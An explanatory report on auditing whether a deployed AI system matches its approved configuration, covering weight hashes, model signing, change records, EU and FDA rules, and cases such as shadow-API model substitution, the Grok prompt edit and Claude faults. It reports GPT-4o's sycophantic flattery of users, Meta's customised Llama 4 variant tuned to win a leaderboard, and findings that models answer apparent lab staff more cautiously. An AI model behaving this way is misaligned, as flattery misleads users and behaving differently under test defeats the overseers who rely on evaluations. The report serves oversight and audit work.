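# Verifying that a deployed AI system is the one that was approved

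## What the audit has to establish, and how deployed systems have differed from tested ones

A configuration audit checks that a product, as built and operated, matches its approved description. The term comes from engineering. For AI, the product is a deployed system such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, and the approval may be a safety test, a certificate, a licence or the company's own decision to release. The approval covers one version on one date, but the company that runs the system can change it afterwards without changing the product's name.

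The audit therefore compares the approved baseline with the deployed system. The baseline is the written, dated record of every component and setting at approval, and the deployed system is everything that shapes the answers users get. If the two differ, the test results on file describe a different system from the one the public is using. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep adjusting the models and the software around them.

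### From a stored file to an answer

A trained language model is a set of files containing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with access to the files can compute a hash of each one, a short number that changes if any bit of the file changes. If the hash of a file on the server matches the hash in the baseline, the two files are for all practical purposes identical. But the model's behaviour during inference (running it to produce an output) also depends on many settings and components outside the weights. These make up the configuration, and a hash of the weights doesn't cover them.

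A deployed system can first differ from the tested one when the operator loads the weights onto servers. The operator may load the wrong file, such as an older version, a newer one, or one with some extra training. The operator may also quantise the weights, which means storing or computing them with fewer bits. This makes the model cheaper to run and slightly changes its outputs. A quantised file has a different hash from the original, but if software quantises the weights while loading them, the file on disk still matches the baseline even though the weights in the chip's memory do not. *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (商傳媒, 2026), a Taiwanese news summary, reports that OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many model providers, allows quantised weights unless users opt out.

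A deployed system can also differ from the tested one in the chips it runs on. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which covers faults in the company's Claude models in August and September 2025, describes in unusual detail how the models are served. Anthropic serves Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and each kind needs its own optimised code. The models are too large for one chip, so the company splits them across tens of chips or more. The same weights therefore run through different software depending on which chips handle a request, and an approval test run on one kind of chip is weaker evidence about the others.

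Before a user's question reaches the model, the product adds text to it, much of which the user rarely sees: the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions; earlier turns of the conversation; descriptions of tools such as web search; and often a setting for how long the model should reason. Filters inspect the request, and a router determines which group of servers, or which model, will receive it. An operator can change any of this without changing the model's weights.

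On the server, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) based on the assembled text, and sampling software picks one. Anthropic's software picks at random from only the most likely tokens, those whose probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. A changed threshold, a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, or an error in sorting the probabilities can change the answer even when the model's weights are correct. Final filters may withhold the finished answer before the user sees it.

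Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows how much configuration matters, because the two products have the same weights. Fable 5 is on general release and has classifiers that detect requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology and stop the model from helping with them. Mythos 5 is available to a small number of vetted partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted. A hash of the weights would be the same for both, so an auditor who relied on it would pass a public service that was running Mythos 5 by mistake. Anthropic ran some tests on Fable 5 and others on Mythos 5, so a baseline for either product would have to record which results belong to it.

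### A match does not make a system safe

The comparison does not establish whether the approved system was any good. The safety audits that Brundage and colleagues propose are much broader, covering deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, the theft of models or data, social harms such as addiction, and how the company governs itself. Much of this calls for judgement, and Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that no standard yet defines a rigorous audit. Whether two systems match is a narrower question that can be answered if the baseline is precise enough.

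A system that matches its baseline can still be dangerous if the original tests missed something. It can also behave differently when tested. Krywko describes August 2026 work by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, which found that frontier models adapt their behaviour to who they appear to be talking to, and answer employees of AI labs somewhat more cautiously. The effects were small on average, but a system with the same weights and configuration might behave slightly better with testers than with the public, and a configuration audit would correctly report a match.

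A difference between the deployed system and the approved one may be harmless or an improvement. The auditor reports it anyway, because the evidence of safety came from the approved system.

A deployed system can come to differ from the approved one in four ways. An operator may deliberately substitute another model or a degraded one. Someone may change the system without permission. The company may approve a change without testing for the property it damages. Or the software may break. A user may notice only that the answers have become worse or strange in each case, but the four causes leave different traces, and an auditor has to look for them in different places.

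### Deliberate substitution

Model substitution means serving a different model, or a degraded version, under the name of the approved one. The best measurements concern resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", third-party services that sell access to well-known models, often at a discount and in countries where the developer does not offer it. (An API is the interface software uses to send requests to a model.) The study found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers and tested three of them, covering 24 endpoints that were each sold as a particular model.

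The main identity test used a behavioural fingerprint, a pattern in a model's outputs that helps identify it. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed the test, and another three deviated substantially from the official model. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through the shadow services. Some scores for harmful answers were lower than the official values and others were higher, in some cases nearly double, so a safety researcher using such a service could have published findings about the wrong model.

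Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint matching a different model is evidence of substitution but not proof, and that it does not establish what the seller intended. A pass applies only to the time of the measurement, because the researchers could not see whether a service changed its models between measurements.

With Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, the mismatch was the other way round, as the public got the released model and the testers had a different one. The testers were users of LMArena, a website that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Meta's launch announcement of 5 April, which Willison (2025) reproduced, reported a score of 1417 there for "an experimental chat version". That put Maverick in second place, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Initial impressions of Llama 4* reported the ranking before Willison realised that the ranked model was not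 the one Meta had released.

On 8 April LMArena said that Meta had customised the ranked version to appeal to human voters and should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). It also released more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the customised version wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). When LMArena tested the released model, it scored below older rivals such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AINews. In fairness to Meta, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that the label included the word "Experimental". Anyone could download the released weights, so if a hash of the tested weights had been recorded on the day of the test, comparing it with a hash of the released ones would have shown in seconds whether the two matched.

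The 2026 cases are harder to classify because the developers disclosed what they were doing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced extra safeguards for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February. Automated monitors send requests that show signs of risky security work to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker hacking skills. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* acknowledges that the monitors sometimes catch harmless requests too. On 12 February a paying user noticed that the model had become slower and felt different, turned on logging, and saw GPT-5.2 listed as the model that had answered. The user's post, *Ask HN* (2026), called the rerouting silent. This was the approved system working as designed if the baseline contains the routing rule, but model substitution if the baseline contains only the name GPT-5.3-Codex.

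DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, replaced a whole model. According to The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026), a critical blog post, every request for "deepseek-v4-pro" would go to the smaller V4.1 Flash from 14 September, at a lower price and with about four days' notice. Because customers did not have to change any code, one who had validated V4 Pro might miss the swap.

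Anthropic's first plan for Fable 5, in June, was even harder to detect from outside. Anthropic announced in the original system card that Fable 5 would become less effective on requests about building frontier AI models, without notice to the user. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the methods: modifying the prompt, steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal state as it runs) or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which usually adds a small set of extra weights and leaves the main weights file unchanged. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. An auditor who sent 10,000 requests resembling ordinary traffic would get about three affected responses, all unmarked.

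AI researchers who read the card protested, and Anthropic apologised and switched to a visible fallback to an older model, Opus 4.8. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported the reversal on 10 June, one day after the card's date. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explained that it had chosen invisible safeguards because it could target them more narrowly and ship them sooner. Anthropic also rewrote the system card and logged the revision. The cards of 9 June and 11 June therefore describe different systems under one title, and a baseline that cited "the system card" without a date would be ambiguous.

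An operator who wants to hide a model swap also controls the records, so an auditor needs evidence that the operator cannot easily influence, such as responses to queries from ordinary-looking accounts or proof from the hardware itself. If the operator swaps models openly, the written routing rules and the logs may well be enough.

### Unapproved change

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone edited the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. For a few hours that day, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide", including in reply to a question about a baseball player's statistics, as 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) recounts. Grok answers in public, so users noticed straight away. Users of a private chat product would probably have taken longer to notice.

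xAI said that the edit violated its policies and that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It did not clear up who had done it, as Gizmodo complained. The company had blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an earlier incident in February too, The Decoder (2025) reported, and the prompts have since appeared on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

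This account of the cause is xAI's own, and an auditor would want to test it. Comparing the live system prompt with the approved one is easy, because both are short texts and the comparison takes no statistics. It is harder to audit change control, the company's procedure for requesting, approving, testing and recording changes. An unapproved change appears in the change log as an edit with no recorded approval, provided that the person who made the edit could not also alter the log. The published prompts help outsiders somewhat, but a file on GitHub does not prove that the servers use it.

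### Approved change without the right test

The approval records for the GPT-4o update of April 2025 were in order. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and OpenAI had released five major updates under that name in about a year. It began rolling out the new version on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

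The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users, although some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, and it launched the update on the basis of the good evaluation and trial results. By Sunday, its monitoring and user feedback had made the problem clear. It changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it began a rollback to the earlier version that took about 24 hours. In less than a week, OpenAI had run at least three different systems under the name GPT-4o. A hash of the weights would have shown on the first day that the model had changed, but not that it had become sycophantic.

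In the strongest case from 2026, a hash would have flagged nothing. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained through March and April that it had got worse, and Fortune (2026) had reported the backlash by 14 April. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long waits made the program appear frozen. It told users about the change, found that most stayed on the new default and disliked the results, and reversed the decision on 7 April.

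On 26 March Anthropic shipped a change meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made the software clear it on every later turn as well, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The code had passed human and automated reviews and several layers of tests, and Anthropic fixed the bug after 15 days. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that capped most final answers at 100 words. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop, and it removed the line on 20 April.

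Anthropic's API and inference layer were unaffected throughout. An auditor who checked the weights and queried the model through the API would have reported a perfect match, even though people using the product were getting a worse system. Anthropic's own staff had partly the same problem, since many used a different build from the public one. The company has promised to change this.

For changes of this kind, the useful evidence is in the change record, which should show what the company changed and which tests it ran before release. The auditor can then compare those tests with the properties that the original approval covered. Laws and contracts have their own rules about which changes need a new approval, but any approved property that the tests did not cover is worth reporting, whether or not those rules require one.

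### Technical fault

Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem described faults in which nobody had chosen to serve anything other than the approved models. On 5 August, a routing error began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests, initially 0.8% of them, to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server, and some were affected more severely because their follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out to its own platforms on 16 September.

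The share of misrouted requests varied widely by cloud platform, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock but staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. An auditor sampling through Vertex AI would therefore need at least 250,000 requests to expect a single misrouted one.

Two further faults began in late August on the servers that use Google's chips. From 25 August to 2 September, a misconfiguration occasionally made the software pick very improbable tokens, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. At about the same time, Anthropic deployed new code for choosing tokens and removed a workaround it believed was no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, and without it the software sometimes dropped the most probable token. Whether the bug appeared depended on how many requests a chip was handling together and on whether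 the engineers' debugging tools were switched on. The engineers rolled the code back for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September. They could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled the code back there too as a precaution.

Users again noticed first, from early August. Anthropic's evaluations missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and the company's privacy rules limited how far engineers could read the conversations that had gone wrong. User complaints can alert an auditor to a possible problem, but they rarely identify the cause. OpenAI's Codex team investigated similar complaints about its coding assistant in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no single large cause, only gradual shifts in behaviour and some smaller faults.

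The files, prompts and approvals may all be in order even when there is a fault, so the auditor has to check the live service's outputs on every platform that carries it. These should be compared with the outputs of a reference copy, which is a copy of the approved system that the auditor controls or trusts. Even this comparison could miss the routing error, since most requests went to the right place, and the server logs would be better evidence.

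## Writing down what was approved and which changes are allowed

The company should write the baseline on the day of approval, because without one an auditor has nothing to compare the deployed system with. An auditor could copy today's system and check against the copy next month, but that would show only whether the system had changed since, not whether today's system is the one that passed the tests. The company could try to reconstruct the approved version from old records, but the people doing this would already know what is running and would have a reason to find a match. The auditor should keep a copy of the baseline, or at least a hash of it, to detect any later changes to the document.

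The baseline also has to contain much more than the model's name, as the GPT-5.3-Codex case showed.

### A baseline for an invented assistant

Suppose a parcel company builds an assistant that answers questions about deliveries and can issue small refunds. The company downloads a model with 30 billion weights and runs it on its own servers. Its baseline might look like this:

| Component | What the baseline records | Can the auditor hash it? |
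|---|---|---|
| Weights | A hash of each file, about 60 GB in total | Yes |
| Tokenizer (the file that defines how to split text into tokens) | A hash of the file | Yes |
| Numerical format | 16-bit weights and arithmetic, with no conversion on loading | No, only a description |
| Serving software | Version number, hash of the installed package, type of chip | The package yes, the chip no |
| System prompt | The full text, with blanks for the date and the customer's name | The fixed text yes; the blanks change by design |
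| Sampling settings | Degree of randomness, probability threshold, maximum length | The settings file yes, but single requests may override it |
| Filters | Hashes of the filter model's files, and the score at which it blocks a message | Yes |
| Tool permissions | May look up parcels and refund up to €50; may not change addresses | The permissions file yes; outside tools only a description |
| Retrieval sources | The company's help pages, who may edit them, and when the assistant's copy updates | Each day's copy yes, but the content changes by design |
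| Memory | Keeps a customer's last five conversations for 90 days | No, it changes by design |
| Live web access | Two customs websites and no others | The list yes; the pages change by design |
| Routing rules | Which requests go to the smaller backup model, and which users are in trials of new versions | The rules yes; the logs show where requests went |

A hash is the best entry for any component that is a file, including short texts such as the system prompt. A description, such as the entry for numerical format, is weaker because the auditor needs other evidence that it is true.

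For components that change by design, the baseline can fix the rules for changing them but not their content. If the company shortens its claims period from 30 days to 14 and updates the help page, the assistant should give a different answer the next day, and the auditor has no reason to object. But the model reads the help pages as part of its input, so someone could add a line telling the assistant to offer every customer a refund, and the weights, prompt and filters would still match the baseline. The auditor therefore needs to know who may edit the pages and whether those people approved each edit. A stored hash of each day's copy would let the auditor confirm later which pages the assistant could read on the day of a complaint. Live web pages are harder to check because the company doesn't control their content or history, so it would have to save what the assistant retrieved.

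The last row matters because developers often test new versions on the public. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from CERRE, a European think tank on regulation, describes the usual method, in which a provider sends randomly selected users to an updated model and compares the results. Two systems are deployed during such a trial, and if the baseline doesn't cover both, the auditor has to report the one it leaves out.

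### What counts as the same

Bit-for-bit identity is the strictest standard. The auditor only has to check whether two files have the same hash, without judging which differences matter. But the hash doesn't show how large a change is, so a corrected spelling mistake in the system prompt looks the same as a complete rewrite. The standard also applies only to stored files, not to the answers users receive.

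The auditor can instead compare outputs, and treat two systems as the same if their outputs for the same inputs match within a numerical tolerance. Some tolerance is necessary because identical weights can produce slightly different numbers on different chips. This standard applies to the running system, so it can catch a conversion during loading that the file hashes miss. However, it covers only the inputs the auditor tries, and somebody has to choose the tolerance.

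Another option is to approve a range of changes. The approval lists the changes that the company may make and the tests that each must pass, and the system stays approved as long as every change is on the list and passes its tests. This suits products that change every week, because a security patch doesn't end the approval. The drawback is that the approval covers versions that didn't exist when it was given, so their safety depends on how good the required tests are.

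A quantised copy of the weights can pass one standard and fail another. Suppose the parcel company converts its model from 16 to 8 bits, which halves the files to about 30 GB. A simple 8-bit scheme rounds each weight to one of 255 evenly spaced values between −1 and 1, so a weight of 0.1237 becomes 0.1260. The new files have different hashes, so the copy fails the identity test.

The auditor then compares the probabilities that the two versions assign to the next token. Repeat runs of the approved version differ by up to 0.001, while the copy differs from it by up to 0.02. The copy fails if the tolerance is 0.005 and passes if it is 0.05. The baseline should therefore include a tolerance set before anyone has seen the results.

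Finally, suppose the approval allows an 8-bit copy that answers at least 970 of 1,000 test questions correctly. The copy gets 975 right, so it is within the approved range, whatever the other two checks showed. The auditor should report that the weights differ from the tested ones and that the approval permits the difference. A copy can still pass by chance, since one that would get 96.5% right in the long run would reach 970 on about one test in five.

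An approved range can be stricter than a requirement for identity or a tolerance. If someone raises the refund limit from €50 to €500, the weights still match and the answers to ordinary questions stay the same, but the assistant is outside its approved range. A sensible baseline would require the weights and filters to be identical to the approved ones, the running model to match within a tolerance, and parts that need regular updates, such as the serving software, to stay within an approved range.

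### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act uses a form of approved range for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, education and law enforcement. (The parcel assistant would probably not count as high-risk.) Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. The Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3 Definitions*, defines a "substantial modification" as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

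The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning while in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications. The Commission's *Recital 128* lists a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. Neither text mentions quantisation. As "substantial modification" is defined, an unplanned 8-bit copy would be one if it affected compliance with a requirement such as accuracy. The provider would have to test the copy to find out.

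The Act also prescribes something close to a baseline. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires technical documentation that includes the system's version, the versions of relevant software, the intended hardware, signed and dated test reports, any changes planned in advance, and relevant changes made later. It does not require hashes, so a provider could comply by identifying the system by version number alone, and an auditor could not tell whether the files behind that number had changed.

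CERRE illustrates the difficulty with a retailer that buys a system for ranking job applicants. The retailer might retrain it on the past year's applications, or lower the cut-off for the shortlist through the vendor's settings page. The vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer one. Any of these changes could affect who gets an interview. Whether a change counts as substantial depends heavily on what the first assessment anticipated. CERRE points out that providers therefore have a strategic choice about how broadly to define that assessment.

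This looks like the weakest part of the EU rule. For most stand-alone high-risk uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so the company that wants to make changes also decides which ones it has foreseen. The Act does not specify how detailed the description of planned changes must be, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes. If almost any version would fit the description, a match means very little, and the auditor should report this.

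Even a narrow range of allowed changes can leave risks that arise between systems. CERRE imagines a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to set its alarm thresholds afterwards. An update allowed under the first system's plan shifts the scores, and the second system may start to miss patients who are getting worse, even though it hasn't been changed. A baseline for the alarm system would have to record which version of the scoring system supplies its scores.

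A series of minor changes can also amount to a substantial one. CERRE suggests that the EU's AI Office consider checking for this periodically, but it wants routine updates to stay outside the regime and warns about the burden of extra checks. Apple and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that supported or advised on the series of papers, though the author alone is responsible for the conclusions.

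The rules do not yet apply to high-risk systems. Their new starting dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), do not change the definition of substantial modification. In June the AI Office was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

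### Change plans for medical devices in the US

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects more detail from makers of medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again for each one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out the plan's three parts: a description of the planned changes, an explanation of how the manufacturer will develop and test them and what results they must achieve, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

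The FDA recommends that the plan for changing a device include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The plan should also state whether updates will happen automatically and whether every device will get the same ones. The letter authorising the device cites the plan's title and version number, so an auditor knows which text applies.

In one of the guidance's invented examples, software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and the plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. The retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. This might be an improvement, but the plan did not include it, so the manufacturer needs a new authorisation before it can offer the feature. In another example, the software recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer makes a change that the plan allows, but needs a new authorisation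 because it tested the change against a different reference standard from the one in the plan.

The intensive care example also shows how to prevent small losses from adding up. The retrained model may detect slightly fewer emergencies, but only within a fixed margin of the original device. Suppose the margin is one percentage point. Comparing each update with the previous version would allow a loss of up to ten points over ten updates, while comparing each with the original keeps the total permitted loss at one point.

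If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seize it. The FDA issued a newer version of the guidance in August 2025. It has the same three parts and does not let manufacturers replace the model without restrictions, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*.

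Fibresolve, a device that helps to diagnose a lung disease, has been updated under such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity (how well it recognises people with and without the disease). The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the update was no worse than the previous version for particular groups.

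Few manufacturers use the plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers 168 AI devices from 2024, of which 28 (16.7%) had one. *April 2026* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, counted three among that month's 27 devices. One month is too short to show a trend, but RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues also found low use from 2023 to 2025 and called it a "missed opportunity".

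Frequent changes are less of a problem for auditors of medical AI devices. The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 of these devices by June 2026, and manufacturers generally lock them after authorisation, according to *AEGIS*. A locked model should keep the same hash until the next authorised version, so an auditor can use the simplest standard, an exact hash match. Chatbots and coding assistants change far more often, so a plan listing the changes allowed for one of them would need many more entries.

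### Models behind another company's interface

Many companies that deploy AI never have the weights. If the parcel company rented its model through another company's API, it could still hash its own prompt, help pages and permissions file, but not the weights, the tokenizer or the serving software. For these it would have only the model's version name, the address it sends requests to, and whatever the supplier tells it.

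The documentation form for the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI reflects this limit. Under "Model authenticity", IBF Solutions' copy of the *Model Documentation Form* suggests a secure hash if the developer distributes the files, or the web address if the model is a service. A hash identifies particular weights, but an address only identifies where to send a request.

Some version names, like GPT-4o in ChatGPT, refer to whatever the supplier currently considers the standard version. Dated version names are better, if the supplier promises not to change the model behind them. But even if the supplier keeps the weights unchanged, its serving software can malfunction, as Anthropic's did in 2025. The deployer should also log the model name returned with each answer, although this is only the supplier's claim, and a dishonest reseller could return any name.

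General-purpose systems often lack an official baseline for comparison too, because, as CERRE notes, they usually have not gone through a conformity assessment. The deployer can partly make up for this by sending the model a fixed set of requests on the day of approval and saving the answers, with the date, the settings and the cloud platform. It should do this early, because it cannot collect more answers once the supplier has retired the model.

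The rest has to come from the contract. CERRE finds that the AI Act contains little on how companies should notify each other of modifications. But the amended Article 25, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, requires the provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The parcel company would have to negotiate similar terms itself. It could ask for dated versions, and for more notice than DeepSeek gave its customers, so it has time to repeat its tests.

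The parcel company could also ask the supplier for a hash of the weights behind each version name. The hash would reveal little, since nobody can work out the weights from it. The company could not check the hash itself, but an auditor with access to the supplier's servers could.

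## Checking the stored files and the change records

An auditor with access to the company's servers can hash the files in production and read the change records. The hashes show whether a file differs from the approved one on the day of the check. The change records span the whole period since approval and include changes to components that the hashes don't cover.

### Comparing the hashes

The auditor should get the approved hashes from someone other than the company under audit, such as the laboratory that tested the model or the regulator that received the baseline. If the company supplies both the hashes and the files, a match shows only that the company's records are consistent with each other.

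Texas has such an arrangement for voting machines. The Texas Secretary of State's *Mastering Hash Validation* explains that the laboratory that tests a machine for federal certification also generates the trusted hashes, which reach the state through a federal commission. A county requests the hashes from the state, which emails an encrypted file and sends the passcode in a second message, according to the office's *Logic and Accuracy Testing* (2023).

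Next, the auditor chooses the servers and recomputes the hashes, preferably on a separate computer. Appel and Greenhalgh, in *Voting Machine Hashcode Testing*, point out that a hacker who can replace a voting machine's software can also make the machine report the expected hash. They quote a federal rule that the check should be possible without using software installed on the voting system. For an AI model, the auditor could copy the files to a computer that the company does not control, or connect the server's storage to one. Hashing rarely takes long. At 500 MB a second, the parcel company's 60 GB of weights would take two minutes.

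A hash comparison can report a match when it should not. Mechler (2020), in *Voting System Examination of Election Systems & Software EVS 6.1.1.0*, describes checking a vote scanner for Texas. He forgot to copy the trusted hashes onto the USB drive, but the vendor's script still reported a match. The script checked only the comparison program's normal output, so it missed the error message, which the program had sent elsewhere. The scripts for several other devices had the same bug. An auditor can catch such errors by running the tool once on a copy with one changed byte and once without the trusted hashes. If it reports a match either time, its earlier matches are unreliable.

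Mechler also learned that the vendor's staff had sometimes run the check for customers. Zero Day's *Voting's Hash Problem* reports that Texas officials objected strongly. For the election management software, the vendor instructed users to create "golden" hashes immediately after installation and use them for every later check, so if someone had installed the wrong version, it would have passed every time.

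An AI company that made the same mistake would leave evidence of it. The reference hashes would date from the installation or the audit instead of the approval, and the testing laboratory would have no matching copy.

Harmless mismatches cause trouble too. WhoWhatWhy reports that the voting machine vendor blamed one discrepancy on a single image file, but the examiners still could not tell expected mismatches from malicious ones. The baseline should name any files that will differ between servers and explain why. The auditor should also look for files that are not in the baseline, since a second set of weights could be in the same folder even if every listed file matches.

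### What a model signature adds

A digital signature lets the auditor check who vouched for a set of hashes, even if the files came from the company under audit. The main standard for signing AI models is the OpenSSF Model Signing specification, from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that hashes every file in the model, including the weights, the tokenizer and the configuration files, and lists the hashes in a manifest. The developer signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the developer should have. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the manifest has not changed since it was signed. The signature is a separate file, so signing does not change the model's files.

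To verify a model, the auditor checks the signature on the manifest, recomputes the hashes of the files on disk and compares them with those in the manifest. If the developer signed each file separately instead, a new tokenizer could end up alongside old weights, and both signatures would still be valid.

Anyone who steals a private key can sign malicious files in the owner's name. Sigstore, a set of signing tools and services, reduces this risk by replacing long-lived keys with short-lived certificates tied to an identity such as an email address. It also records each signature in a public log. The log entry includes a timestamp, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* notes, so an auditor can check whether the company signed the files before or after the approval. Google, which helped develop the model-signing software, recommends Sigstore as the default.

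The auditor has to specify whose signature to expect, because an attacker can produce a valid signature under another name. IBM's *Signature verification* tells users to check for one particular IBM address. Its command also skips two version-control paths. Skipping them is probably harmless, but an auditor should read any such list of exclusions, because the check would not detect a change in a skipped file.

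Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It signs them just before publication. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, warns that an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and publication. The paper therefore recommends signing as early as possible and considers a second signature at publication worthwhile.

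A valid signature proves only that the files are the ones the signer signed. The Coalition for Secure AI acknowledges that a signature does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. The larger problem for a configuration audit is that a developer signs many versions. The approved weights, last year's weights and an untested 8-bit copy could all carry valid signatures from the same company, so the auditor still has to compare the hashes in the manifest with those in the baseline.

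It would help if the approver signed a statement about the model too. The Coalition for Secure AI also envisages signed statements about a model's properties, such as its benchmark score, and these can come from someone other than the developer. A testing laboratory could sign a statement that the model with a particular hash had passed its tests. The auditor could then check the file's hash against the one in the statement, wherever the file had been stored.

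### Following a change from request to release

If the approval allows a range of changes, the auditor must also check whether each change went through the required steps. GAO's *FISCAM* (2026), a US government manual for auditing computer systems, tells auditors to inspect a sample of changes and the evidence that staff authorised, tested and approved them before release. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) adapts this to AI. For each sampled change, the auditor looks for an approved change record, the linked versions of code, data and weights, a comparison of test results with the previous version, and a release that fits the approval.

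Suppose the parcel company rewrites the refund instructions in its system prompt. The auditor finds these four records:

| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change request | 2 June: shorten the refund instructions |
| Test report | 4 June: passed; hash of the prompt begins 7f3a |
| Approval | 5 June, 14:00, by the head of product |
| Deployment log | 5 June, 11:20; hash of the prompt begins c918 |

The company released the prompt 2 hours and 40 minutes before the approval, and the released prompt wasn't the one that had passed the test. An auditor who checked only that the paperwork existed would still pass this change, because all of it does. Someone may have corrected a spelling mistake after the test or removed the refund limit, so the auditor has to read both texts. It also matters whether the person who released the prompt could have approved it too.

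Sometimes a record is missing. Auditors should ordinarily count an item they cannot examine as a deviation, according to *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, the US regulator that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Otherwise a company could improve its result by losing records. Auditors of computer systems often find that approvals are missing. In one report, the GSA Office of Inspector General, a US government watchdog, recommended that GSA enforce its own rule on formal approval of patches to three systems and keep the documents.

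Emergency changes need different treatment because a company can't always wait for a committee. OpenAI's Sunday-night edit to the GPT-4o system prompt was a reasonable response to a model that was already doing harm. GAO expects staff to put emergency changes through the normal review, testing and approval shortly afterwards. When this process fails, it is usually because staff skip that later review, and the temporary fix becomes permanent without being tested.

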